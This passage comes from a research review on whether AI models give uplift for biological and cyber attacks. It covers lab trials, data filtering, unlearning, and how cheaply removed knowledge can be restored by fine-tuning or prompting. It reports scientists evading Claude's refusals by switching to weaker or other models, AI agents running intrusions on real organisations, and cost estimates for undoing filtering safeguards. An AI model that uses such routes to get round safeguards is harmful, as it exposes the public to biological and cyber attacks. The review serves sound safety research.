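The trial showed no sign that gains multiply across tasks. The combined estimate for the whole core sequence was slightly lower than the estimate for a single task. If gains did multiply, a gain of 1.4 times at each of ten independent steps would make complete success nearly thirty times as likely.

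The trial may also understate or overstate what a real attacker would gain. Participants couldn't study between sessions and had no reason to be as determined as a terrorist. But they had a laboratory and materials ready to use, and they didn't have to combine the tasks into one project.

Tacit knowledge explains only part of the result. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because video shows technique better than text does. But the task novices did fairly well on even without models was growing cells, which experts had expected to be hard because it depends on practised technique. Novices did much worse at assembling DNA. Participants who used models asked for materials sooner but were right no more often, because the models often recommended the wrong sequences and reagents. These mistakes came from failures in the models' knowledge or reasoning, and a better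 model might not make them.

### Results on a screen

Models look much more capable in tests done on a computer. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety built the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in practical laboratory work. Many of its questions require picking every correct statement from a list. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues that the long training needed to work with dangerous pathogens has until now limited how many people could misuse them.

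If o3 can answer these questions, at least some of what virologists learn at the bench can be put into words. But o3 was also one of the models that Hong and colleagues gave their participants, and access to a model that outscored most experts did not make novices much more likely to finish the work.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on several sets of biology problems that needed only a computer. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that is a ratio of odds, and accuracy rose about three and a half times. On some tasks, novices with models did better than experts. The gains varied a lot. On a programming task about designing DNA fragments, the average score was 0.78 with models and 0.17 without, while on long written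 answers about virology, the group with models scored slightly lower.

The large gain in fragment design matters because many people in Hong and colleagues' trial failed at a related task. AI agents are also starting to do some of the hands-on lab work. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks that combine biology and programming, leading models matched or exceeded human experts. In a further experiment, an OpenAI model wrote and ran the instructions for a laboratory robot, which assembled DNA. An attacker would still need the robot, but would need less pipetting skill.

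No published laboratory trial seems to have tested novices using models from 2026. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, still relied on Hong and colleagues for this kind of evidence. So the main result supporting the sceptics concerns models more than a year old, and newer models do better on some of the tasks those models failed.

### Can know-how be written down?

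Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reject the idea that the need for tacit knowledge reliably stops attackers. They argue that people can describe in words what makes a technical project succeed, and that language models can therefore teach it. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemistry to build an explosive. They also questioned three models from 2024 about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, and judged the guidance accurate.

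The Norwegian example shows that a determined person can sometimes manage without a teacher. It may not apply as well to biology, where the material is alive and can die or become contaminated. Brent and McKelvey's dialogues are evidence about what models can explain. The laboratory trial tested what novices can do with such explanations, and most participants failed even though they had later models than the ones Brent and McKelvey questioned. The trial lasted only eight weeks, however, and someone with a year might learn to use more of the advice.

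Li and colleagues, who made the WMDP test, give other reasons to care about knowledge even if a lack of it isn't the main obstacle today. Laboratory automation and firms that do experiments for customers may weaken the other obstacles. Some knowledge can help a person get around controls on equipment and materials. Knowledge of a more dangerous agent can also increase the harm from a successful attack, even if it doesn't make success more likely. Arguments about uplift can easily miss this last reason because uplift measures only the chance of success.

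### Users who are already scientists

A trained biologist has much of the tacit knowledge that novices lack, and can ask better questions and spot bad answers, but may still lack time, a good experimental design or knowledge of another branch of the field. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases of working scientists who used Claude models for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm.

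In one case, a customer of a company reselling access to Claude had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour, including the hypothesis, experimental design and contingency plans. In another, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The safeguards on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used weaker ones, and Anthropic judged their help to be mostly clerical. In a third, a service for virologists used another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

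Anthropic has no comparison group, and these scientists could presumably have done much of the work without Claude. It says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat. In 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases do show that people with laboratories and relevant skills want these models enough to evade restrictions. Anthropic also says its 2025 models clearly could not give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous research, but that it can no longer say this of its current models.

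A small group of skilled people could account for more of the danger than a large group of novices. Suppose 1,000 novices attempt an attack and a model raises each one's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.02%. That adds 0.1 expected successes. If ten trained people try and the model raises each one's chance from 10% to 13%, that adds 0.3.

This result gives sceptics less reason to be reassured by trials with novices. It also weakens the case for removing knowledge from models, because a virologist can read the missing papers herself and would still benefit from a model that is good at planning and analysis. If skilled users are the main concern, who can use a strong model probably matters more than which facts about viruses it has learned.

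### Computer security has fewer obstacles in between

In computer security, a model that works out how to break into a network can also carry out the attack itself, without needing a laboratory or trained people. It therefore provides the skilled labour that many attackers lack, as well as factual knowledge.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests AI models on a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version completed it in 6 of 10. If all the steps were equally hard and independent, these results would correspond to success rates of about 96.3% and 98.4% per step, so a modest improvement at each step would double the number of completed attacks.

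Each version made only ten attempts. If the two were equally good, the later one would still come out at least this far ahead about 18% of the time. The more important result is that either version could finish at all, though a simulation may be easier than a real network whose staff are watching for intruders.

Anthropic's report includes attacks on real organisations. In one, criminals went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Anthropic says that individuals ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. This is the company's own judgement, and similar criminals were stealing data long before they had AI. But the attackers used models weaker than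 Mythos Preview, and they didn't have to get through a physical step, such as growing a cell culture, that could fail before the models' output did damage.

People still chose the targets in these attacks, but the sceptics' argument is much weaker here than in biology. The model can carry out the instructions it gives, so a company can't rely on attackers being unable to follow them.

### What would settle the question in biology

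Repeating Hong and colleagues' trial with current models would help, but it would not quite answer the question about knowledge, because the trial compared people who had models with people who had none. If the group with models had done far better, the reason might have been dangerous knowledge or help that any capable assistant can give, such as explaining a manual or planning a week's work.

Researchers could separate these by adding a third group whose model is equally capable but has never learned dual-use biology. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models are the right idea, though they are much too weak for this purpose. Possible results, with invented completion rates, would mean roughly the following:

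| Internet alone | Filtered model | Unfiltered model | What was probably in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 8% | 25% | Missing knowledge that filtering removes |
| 7% | 24% | 25% | A lack of general help |
| 7% | 8% | 8% | Hands-on skill, time or something else models don't supply |

The trial would need very roughly 400 people in each group, about five times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%. It should include people with a biology degree as well as novices, and participants should have to complete the whole process in order, using a harmless virus and ordering their own materials. A finding of no difference would support the sceptics only if the interval around it was narrow enough to exclude any effect worth worrying about.

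Even a clear result would not show how much models help people carry out an attack, as opposed to laboratory work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a possible future repeat of the trial in which models made people five times as likely to succeed. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. This is a judgement, but it suggests they expected other obstacles to offset much of the gain.

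The answer would also go out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the trial ended, when newer models were already available. If a trial found that models help very little, that result would need checking again with each new generation, though a finding that they help a great deal would probably remain true as they improve.

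## Whether harmful knowledge can be separated from useful knowledge

Removing harmful knowledge from a model can also remove useful knowledge. How well developers can separate the two depends partly on how accurately they can sort the training text, and partly on how much of the harmful knowledge the model can still learn from the remaining text.

### How developers filter training data

O'Brien and colleagues gave one of the most detailed public accounts of pretraining data filtering. Their procedure has five steps:

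1. A language model reads 15,231 papers on biology relevant to weapons and picks out technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. After some pruning, the list has 6,178 terms.
2. A program searches all of the roughly 410 million documents in the main training set for these terms. It keeps any document with fewer than two of them, which is nearly 92% of the set.
3. A classifier, a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads what is left and scores each document from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to contain the unwanted knowledge.
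4. The researchers choose a threshold and remove every document that scores above it.
5. They train a new model from scratch on the remaining text, then test it on the forget domain and the retain domain.

The amount of text the filter removes depends heavily on the classifier's threshold. The list of terms alone removed 8.42% of the main training set, or about 34.5 million documents. Adding the classifier with a threshold of 0.5 reduced this to 0.94%, so only about one in nine of those documents scored above 0.5. Many of the others were presumably harmless, since the list included terms such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little, and for their main models they used either the list alone or a threshold of about 0.01.

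Building and running the most compute-intensive version of the filter took 0.83% as much computing as training one model. Experimenting with filters takes much more, because a developer has to train another model to see the full effect of a different threshold.

### What the filtered models lost

O'Brien and colleagues tested knowledge of biology in two ways. The strict multiple-choice test is WMDP without the easily guessed questions. In the fill-in test, the model never sees the options together, and the researchers check which option it assigns the highest probability. Guessing scores 25% on both. The last column shows the average score on four tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

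| How they filtered | Strict multiple-choice | Fill-in | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| List alone | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| List alone, then list and classifier in the final stage of training | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| List and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The two biology tests gave different results for how much knowledge the filtering removed. The filtered models lost essentially all of their advantage over guessing on the fill-in test, and between 42% and 50% of it on the multiple-choice test. The difference may come from tricks for answering multiple-choice questions, which a model can learn without knowing any biology, but it also shows how much conclusions about filtering can depend on the test.

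General performance barely declined. The apparent improvement in the third row comes almost entirely from one reading test, so it probably doesn't mean that filtering makes models smarter. O'Brien and colleagues claim only that they saw no loss of ability outside biology. A filter that removes documents for mentioning vaccines could still make a model less useful to a biologist while barely changing these averages.

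They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 24,453 papers relevant to the biology test, in two passes. The filtered models resisted this throughout the fine-tuning, which took about 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The best earlier defences, which developers apply after training, failed after less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. One of these is circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activity when it processes hazardous text. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not change the filtered models' biology scores.

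An attack of 300 million tokens is still small, at less than 0.06% of the text used to train the models. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run thousands more for little extra money. They think collecting good material would be harder, since making the WMDP test and its collections of papers cost over $200,000. The models relearned less when they were fine-tuned on high-scoring documents that the filter had removed than when they were fine-tuned on these papers.

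Filtering failed against an easier attack, which was to supply the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and included the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, so the two defences cover different weaknesses. But no combination they tested stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

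### A smaller effect at Anthropic

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports similar experiments at Anthropic. When the researchers filtered out documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model's margin above chance shrank by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores on general knowledge, code, prose and ordinary science did not fall significantly.

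A third sounds like more than it is. If the model either knows an answer or guesses blindly, and knows a share *k* of the answers, then its score is

*k + (1 − k) ÷ 4.*

A score of 33.7% means that the model knew about 12 answers in 100, and 30.8% means that it knew about 8. Each score has a margin of 0.4 points, so the true reduction could plausibly be anything from a quarter to two fifths. An attacker would have got little help from either model. If filtering removed the same third of what a model knew when it scored 79%, that model would still score 61% and know nearly half the answers. But evidence from larger models suggests that the fraction removed might grow.

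Chen and colleagues also tested several classifiers on documents that Claude had written for the purpose. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written description of harmful content, did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. (F1 combines the share of harmful documents that a classifier catches with the share of flagged documents that are harmful.) A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole training set, so they used it only as a second step after the small model. Puzzlingly, this two-step filter slightly increased the trained model's knowledge of weapons, and the small model alone worked better.

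Chen and colleagues suggest that the test documents were too unlike real ones. The harmful documents were Claude's answers to WMDP questions and the harmless ones were its answers to ordinary science questions, whereas a real training set has lecture notes, forum arguments and news stories that are only partly about weapons. They also suspect that a short description captures what counts as harmful less well than labelled examples do. The second step may also have mostly put documents back, including some that taught the model something. Whatever the reason, a classifier's high score is weak evidence that its filter will work, and developers have to train a model to find out.

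### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even if only one sentence matters, so it can let through more unwanted material than it seems to. For example, OpenAI's GPT-2 learned a little French from stray phrases in mostly English pages.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to have any dangerous capability, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. One of their example documents is about growing vegetables without soil and mentions in passing that the method lowers the risk of *E. coli*. A token filter can remove the medical phrase and keep the text about gardening.

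Their classifier scores each token using the words on both sides of it, because "virus" can mean a disease or a computer program. They tried two ways of filtering. In masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. In removal, a blank placeholder replaces each medical token.

Rathi and Radford measured the loss by how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model would need only about one seven-thousandth of the training computing to match it after token removal, and about one thirtieth after document filtering. Both kinds of filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but not in other subjects. When the token-filtered models had to write their own answers, they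 were correct at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, and one produced the claim that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

Both kinds of filtering worked better as models got larger, at least between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same trend for document filtering up to 5 billion parameters. They speculate that a small model improves on any subject mainly by learning how language works in general, which it can do from other text. More of a larger model's improvement would come from material specific to the subject, so it would lose more when that material is missing.

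The trend may not continue. Rathi and Radford warn that a large enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip past a filter, or from a handful that someone puts in the prompt. The largest model in any of these experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, and O'Brien and colleagues did not train theirs to compete with the best models of that size.

### Teaching an ignorant model to refuse

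If a model knows nothing about a subject, it might also fail to recognise the questions it should refuse. Earlier research on toxic language gave some support to this worry, because models trained on less of it were sometimes harder to steer away from it. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. But the document-filtered model refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones.

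Rathi and Radford think the task is fairly easy for a token-filtered model because it only has to distinguish words it has learned to use from words it hasn't. Toxic language is different because it often consists of familiar words used in a nasty way. If this explanation is right, a filtered model should have trouble telling two filtered subjects apart, and they found that their filtered models were poor at distinguishing text about neurology from text about infectious disease. A developer who filtered out both subjects would therefore struggle to train the model to refuse questions about only one of them, though this matters less if the model has no useful answers about either.

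### Knowledge in removable parameters

Every kind of filter makes mistakes. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to their labels, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried a method that tolerates more errors. They let the model learn from the unwanted text, but steered what it learned into a small set of parameters that they could later delete.

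During training, when the model reads text labelled as biology, only the reserved parameters change. When it reads text confidently labelled as something else, the researchers switch off the reserved parameters, so the model learns to do without them. When the label is uncertain, all parameters are on and can change. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero.

The method tolerates labelling errors because unlabelled biology text also tends to change the reserved parameters. Once these have begun to specialise in biology, the model relies mostly on them to process new biology text, so they also change the most when it learns from that text. Shilov and colleagues measured this with English and Spanish children's stories, treating Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. In one test they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted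 the reserved parameters, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% as much. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it.

In a more realistic test, they trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. They compared it with two models trained on filtered data, one without biology articles and the other also without articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At the same level of general performance, their model was worse at biology than either filtered model. The method slowed learning of everything else by 5% or 6%, which would be expensive in a large training run.

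One training run also produces two models, because the developer can keep a copy with the reserved parameters intact. Roland and colleagues extended this to four subjects, each with its own removable module: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The modules can be on or off in any combination, so one run yields 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model. In their main comparison, of five versions, the method needed a fifth of the computing required to train five filtered models. It also worked better than filtering when half of the training data had no labels.

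A developer could use this to give vetted virologists a fuller model without training a separate one. It could also release the weights of the reduced model, but would still have to guard those of the full model. The design is promising but unproven. Both groups judged what their models knew mainly by how well they predicted text, and neither showed that the separation lasts through the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. Roland and colleagues add that closely entangled capabilities may be impossible to separate by any method.

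### Why unlearning proved fragile

Unlearning, the earlier approach, is attractive because the developer doesn't have to train a new model. RMU, a widely used method proposed by Li and colleagues, fine-tunes the model so that hazardous text produces internal activity resembling random noise, while activity on other text stays about the same. RMU can bring WMDP scores close to chance, so on that test it looks at least as good as filtering.

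Fine-tuning shows the difference. Shilov and colleagues removed biology from their Wikipedia models in several ways, then measured how much biology text each model had to read before it predicted biology as well as the original:

| How they removed biology | Fine-tuning steps to recover | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
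| Deleting reserved parameters | 350 | 92 million |

Rathi and Radford found a similar gap. Their largest model needed about 13 times as much text to recover from token removal as from RMU, and this gap grew with model size. Roland and colleagues found that fine-tuning on half a million tokens reversed most of the effect of another unlearning method.

This is probably because unlearning interferes with how a model uses its knowledge but leaves much of the knowledge in its parameters. A little training is then enough to restore the model's ability to use it, whereas a filtered model has to learn the material for the first time.

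Researchers continue to propose better methods. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, aims at the problem of removing a harmful use of a concept without damaging the benign ones. A layer of a language model works on long lists of numbers called activations. Ronchetti records the activations that benign questions about a dual-use subject produce and finds the main directions in which they lie. The method then changes the model only in the remaining directions. If *h* is an activation, *b* is the part of it that lies along the benign directions, and *ΔW* is the change to the layer's parameters, then the layer's output changes by

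*ΔW × (h − b).*

If a benign question lies entirely along the benign directions, *h* equals *b* and nothing changes. This isn't guaranteed for a benign question that differs from the ones Ronchetti recorded.

The formula also shows why overlap is a problem. Suppose activations have only two numbers, and benign questions produce (1, 0). If a harmful question produces (0.6, 0.8), the method can act on the 0.8. If it produces (0.98, 0.2), almost all of the activation lies in the benign direction, and the method can act only on the 0.2. Ronchetti argues that questions about checking a security patch and questions about exploiting the flaw tend to be close together, because they use the same vocabulary and mostly the same reasoning.

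The results vary a lot between models. One version of the method cut the share of harmful requests that Qwen3.5-4B complied with from 22.5% to 3.9%, but cut Gemma-3-4B's only from 30.6% to 23.3%. Both still answered all the matched benign questions. Another version lowered Gemma's score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 41.1% to 39.1%, removing about an eighth of its advantage over guessing, and Granite's from 38.4% to 31.5%, removing about half. Ronchetti reports that the unlearning resisted 100 steps of fine-tuning, whereas a standard method lost half its effect within 30. However, O'Brien and colleagues tried 10,000 steps.

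### Facts come away more cleanly than skills

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could use a passage they were given because they could still read scientific writing. Filtering had removed facts, which come from relatively few documents, but not this ability, which comes from millions of documents on every subject.

Filtering removes little of some kinds of knowledge. In one of their smaller experiments, Roland and colleagues trained a model on children's stories but left out every story about a deadline or time limit. The model predicted the omitted stories as well as an unfiltered model did after 65% of its training. In Rathi and Radford's experiment with medicine, the corresponding figure for document filtering was about 3%. The comparison is rough, because the models were of very different sizes and the two groups calculated the figures differently. But the gap is plausible, because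 a story about a deadline uses much the same words and plots as any other story, whereas medicine has many terms and facts of its own.

How easily a filter can remove an ability seems to depend on how much of it a model can learn from the text that remains, more than on whether it is a fact or a skill. Speaking Spanish is a skill, but a filter can remove it easily because English stories teach almost no Spanish. General skills are hard to remove because nearly all text teaches them.

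For biology, this suggests that filtering can be fairly effective at keeping a model from learning measured details about particular pathogens, but much less effective at keeping it from learning to plan experiments or work out why one failed. Trained biologists would mostly want help with that planning and troubleshooting.

### Why software is the hard case

Attacking software depends mostly on skills that a model would still learn from the text left after filtering. To write an exploit, a model has to read unfamiliar code, predict what the program will do with strange input, write more code and correct it when it doesn't work. Programmers do all of these things when they fix a crash. Filtering out published exploits would probably reduce the model's knowledge of specific known flaws, but it would not remove the general skills that apparently made Mythos Preview successful.

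Much of the useful material about security is also hard to separate from the harmful material. The public record of a repaired flaw usually explains what went wrong and shows the corrected code. These records give a model many good examples of how to write safe programs, but they also teach it which mistakes to look for in programs that nobody has repaired. A token filter could delete the explanation and leave the correction, but a capable model can often infer the mistake by comparing the old code with the new.

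Roland and colleagues' removable cybersecurity module doesn't show that this problem can be solved. They trained the module on cybersecurity research papers and measured the effect of removing it by how badly the model then predicted the text of such papers. A model could get worse at that and still be just as good at finding flaws in code. WMDP's cybersecurity questions have a similar limitation.

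A better test would be to train two models on the same code, but with security material removed from one model's training data, and ask both to write exploits and repair flaws. If the filtered model were much worse at writing exploits but not at repairing flaws, that would be good evidence that developers can separate the two skills. None of the filtering experiments discussed here did this, and their models were probably too small to write a serious exploit even without filtering.

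## Whether a model kept ignorant stays ignorant

A model that never learned a subject can still acquire it later. Someone can train it on the missing material, or supply the material in a prompt or through a search tool. A capable enough model might also use what it already knows to work out some of the missing material. Researchers have measured how much effort retraining takes much better than they have measured the other two routes.

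### Training the knowledge back in

Maiwald and colleagues, including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, made the most thorough measurement. They trained protein models in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. The models learned by filling in amino acids hidden in known sequences.

Maiwald and colleagues then tested, among other things, how well each model predicted the effects of mutations. They used 217 sets of laboratory measurements, 31 of them on viral proteins. Each set records how well many mutated versions of one protein work. The model ranks the same versions, and its score is the rank correlation between its ranking and the measured one, which is 1 if the orders match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated.

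At the largest model size, removing viral proteins from the training data lowered the average score on viral proteins by 0.124 and left the score on other proteins almost unchanged. The effect grew with size because, between the smallest and largest models, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by only 0.071 with it. The filtered models still improved without any viral proteins to learn from, presumably because viral proteins obey the same chemistry as all others.

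The average also covers large differences between virus families. Scores for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, fell by 0.342, while scores for the influenza family fell by only 0.018. Retroviruses account for just six of the 31 sets of measurements but slightly more than half of the total decline. The unfiltered models were best at retroviruses, so filtering had more knowledge to remove there.

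Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed proteins until they matched the unfiltered models at filling in hidden amino acids of viral proteins. The costs below are for models trained with a slightly stricter filter, which also removed close relatives of viral proteins. They assume $4 an hour for an H100, a chip widely used to train AI models. An exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations.

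| Parameters | Fall in viral mutation score | Computing needed to recover (exaFLOPs) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | Not statistically significant | Under 0.04 | Under $0.15 |
| 35 million | Not statistically significant | Under 0.04 | Under $0.15 |
| 150 million | Not statistically significant | 0.29 to 0.44 | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | 0.068 | 4.1 to 4.6 | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | 0.124 | 14 to 24 | $47 to $79 |

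Recovering the ability to predict mutations cost even less, roughly $16 to $23 for the largest model. The cost rises with model size, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. If it rose in proportion to the number of parameters, retraining a model with 300 billion would cost about $5,000 to $8,000, which is too little to deter a criminal gang, though it would deter a student.

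Maiwald and colleagues recovered some of the ability without using any viral data. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins raised its viral score from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. On a separate collection of viral measurements, the same training closed only 33% of the gap. The unfiltered model also improved with this training, so it stayed well ahead.

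These costs leave out the work of finding and organising the sequences, though most are public. The study also covers only one model design, which is relatively weak on viruses, with one training run for each combination of size and filter. The scores measure how well the model predicts viral proteins, and nobody yet knows how to convert that into a risk of harm. The figures above imply that even the unfiltered model scored only about 0.26 on viral mutations.

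### Evo 2

Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on DNA. Its developers excluded from the training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) introduced BioRiskEval, a set of tests that measure how robust this kind of filtering is.

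Wei, Siegel and Henderson (2025), in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, report that 50 steps of fine-tuning were enough for the 7-billion-parameter version to predict the withheld kind of sequence about as well as harmless sequences from its original training. This took less than an hour on one H100, so it would cost under $4 at the price Maiwald and colleagues assumed. The fine-tuning data came from related viruses, and the model generalised from them to the ones its developers had wanted to exclude.

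Wei and colleagues also found that Evo 2 contained some of the knowledge that filtering was meant to keep out, even without fine-tuning. They used linear probes, which are simple formulas that compute a prediction from a model's internal activity. The probes predicted the effects of viral mutations about as well as an unfiltered protein model did.

This second result is less worrying than it sounds. The correlation was only about 0.2, which Wei and colleagues call far too low for reliable misuse. The unfiltered model was also from the ESM-2 family, which Maiwald and colleagues describe as relatively poor on viral proteins, so matching it is not very impressive. A better comparison would be an Evo 2 trained on everything, but none of these researchers had one. Maiwald and colleagues make the same objection to another experiment, in which James Black and others improved some of Evo 2's dual-use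 capabilities by fine-tuning it on excluded genomes. Without an unfiltered Evo 2, we can't tell how much capability the filter had removed or how much of it the fine-tuning restored.

The two groups seem to disagree about how far knowledge spreads between viruses. In the protein models with 650 million parameters, removing some viral families had little effect on performance on the others, so what a model learns from one family seems to apply mostly to that family. Evo 2 learned about the withheld viruses from their relatives. These findings can both be true if a model learns a lot about a virus from its close relatives and very little from distant families. In that case, restricting data on one dangerous species would achieve little while data on its near relatives stayed public.

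### Hundreds of times harder, and still cheap

The University of Oxford's (2025) announcement of the *Deep Ignorance* results quoted Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, as saying that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". A year later, Maiwald and colleagues estimated that someone with suitable training material could reverse the safeguard for less than $100.

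They based this on the running times O'Brien and colleagues reported. A single fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps takes close to ten hours on an H200, a newer chip than the H100, and costs about $50 at $5 an hour.

Filtering was still a large improvement on earlier safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues write that those had struggled to survive more than a few dozen steps. If that means 30 steps, undoing one of them costs about 15 cents at the same rate. Undoing filtering costs $50, more than 300 times as much.

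Tamper resistance can be relative or absolute. Relative tamper resistance is how much more effort it takes to undo one safeguard than another, and researchers can use it to judge whether their methods are improving. Absolute tamper resistance is how that effort compares with an attacker's resources, and it determines whether the safeguard stops anyone. A safeguard can therefore be "orders of magnitude more resistant" than another and still be "cheap to undo".

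The $100 estimate is uncertain because Maiwald and colleagues treat a run of 10,000 steps as about enough to recover the lost performance, whereas O'Brien and colleagues report that their filtered models resisted all 10,000 steps. If a run of that length isn't enough, the attack would need longer runs or better material, but even a run twice as long would cost only about $100.

The assumption about material matters more. The WMDP project, which supplied the papers O'Brien and colleagues used, cost about 4,000 times as much as the run. Much of that money presumably paid experts to write test questions, which an attacker wouldn't need. But choosing thousands of relevant papers takes some knowledge of the subject, and the people an ignorant model is meant to stop often lack it.

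### Supplying the knowledge in a prompt

Giving a model the missing information in its input takes almost no effort, and O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models used it well. Some protein models may have the same weakness, because they look up related sequences while making a prediction. Maiwald and colleagues suspect that filtering would work less well on these models, but they did not test any.

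A prompt can only partly replace training. A prompt of a million tokens would hold a third of one percent of the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used for fine-tuning, and the user has to know which passages to include. A search tool helps with both problems, because the model can look for one passage at a time and decide what to look for next.

A developer can restrict searches only on its own service, and anyone can connect an open-weight model to any search engine or private library. Filtering published facts out of an open-weight model's training data therefore mainly protects against people who question the model without connecting it to other sources. Filtering protects better against the use of knowledge that nobody has written down in one place.

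### Designing proteins without specialised models

Prompts and fine-tuning both require somebody to have the missing material. A model that could work it out would not need anyone to supply it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, is the closest recent evidence. It reports that GPT-6 models can design new proteins using only reasoning and ordinary programming tools, a task for which biologists normally use specialised AI models. If a general model can do the same work, filtering or withholding the specialised ones gives less protection.

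GPT-6.2 proposed shapes for small proteins meant to attach to five targets of medical interest, and OpenAI had a partner, Onava, test some of the designs in a laboratory. According to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026), 35 of the 322 candidates (10.9%) attached to their target, including at least one for each target. The original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised model, reported higher rates, but such rates depend on how strictly a laboratory selects candidates and what it counts as attachment.

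In another experiment, the model wrote new amino-acid sequences for proteins whose shape was already known. For three unpublished shapes, 14 of 107 sequences worked. Two sequences for the same shape showed signs of working despite differing at 44 positions, which OpenAI presents as an indication that the model does more than memorise. In a computer test of building proteins around specified features, 43.7% of an unreleased OpenAI model's designs met the criteria, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's.

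In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 relied on a specialised model to supply the sequences and on others to help choose which candidates to make. OpenAI calls predicting a complete protein's structure a clear weakness of its models. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI*, reports that Martin Pačesa, a structural biologist at the University of Zurich, expects specialised models to remain better at most individual tasks. The results come from OpenAI, and other scientists had not yet formally reviewed them.

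UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* adds that some scientists suspect that the models partly reproduced their training data. When a model that has read the literature on proteins designs one without special software, it shows that it can do without the software, but not that it could do without the literature. To test whether it needs the literature, a developer would have to remove protein biology from a strong general model's training data and then give it the same tasks. OpenAI compared GPT-6 with specialised models instead.

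The filtered model would probably do worse, but it could still make some progress by reasoning about physics and chemistry. It would struggle most with facts that only experiments reveal.

### Rebuilding a withheld tool

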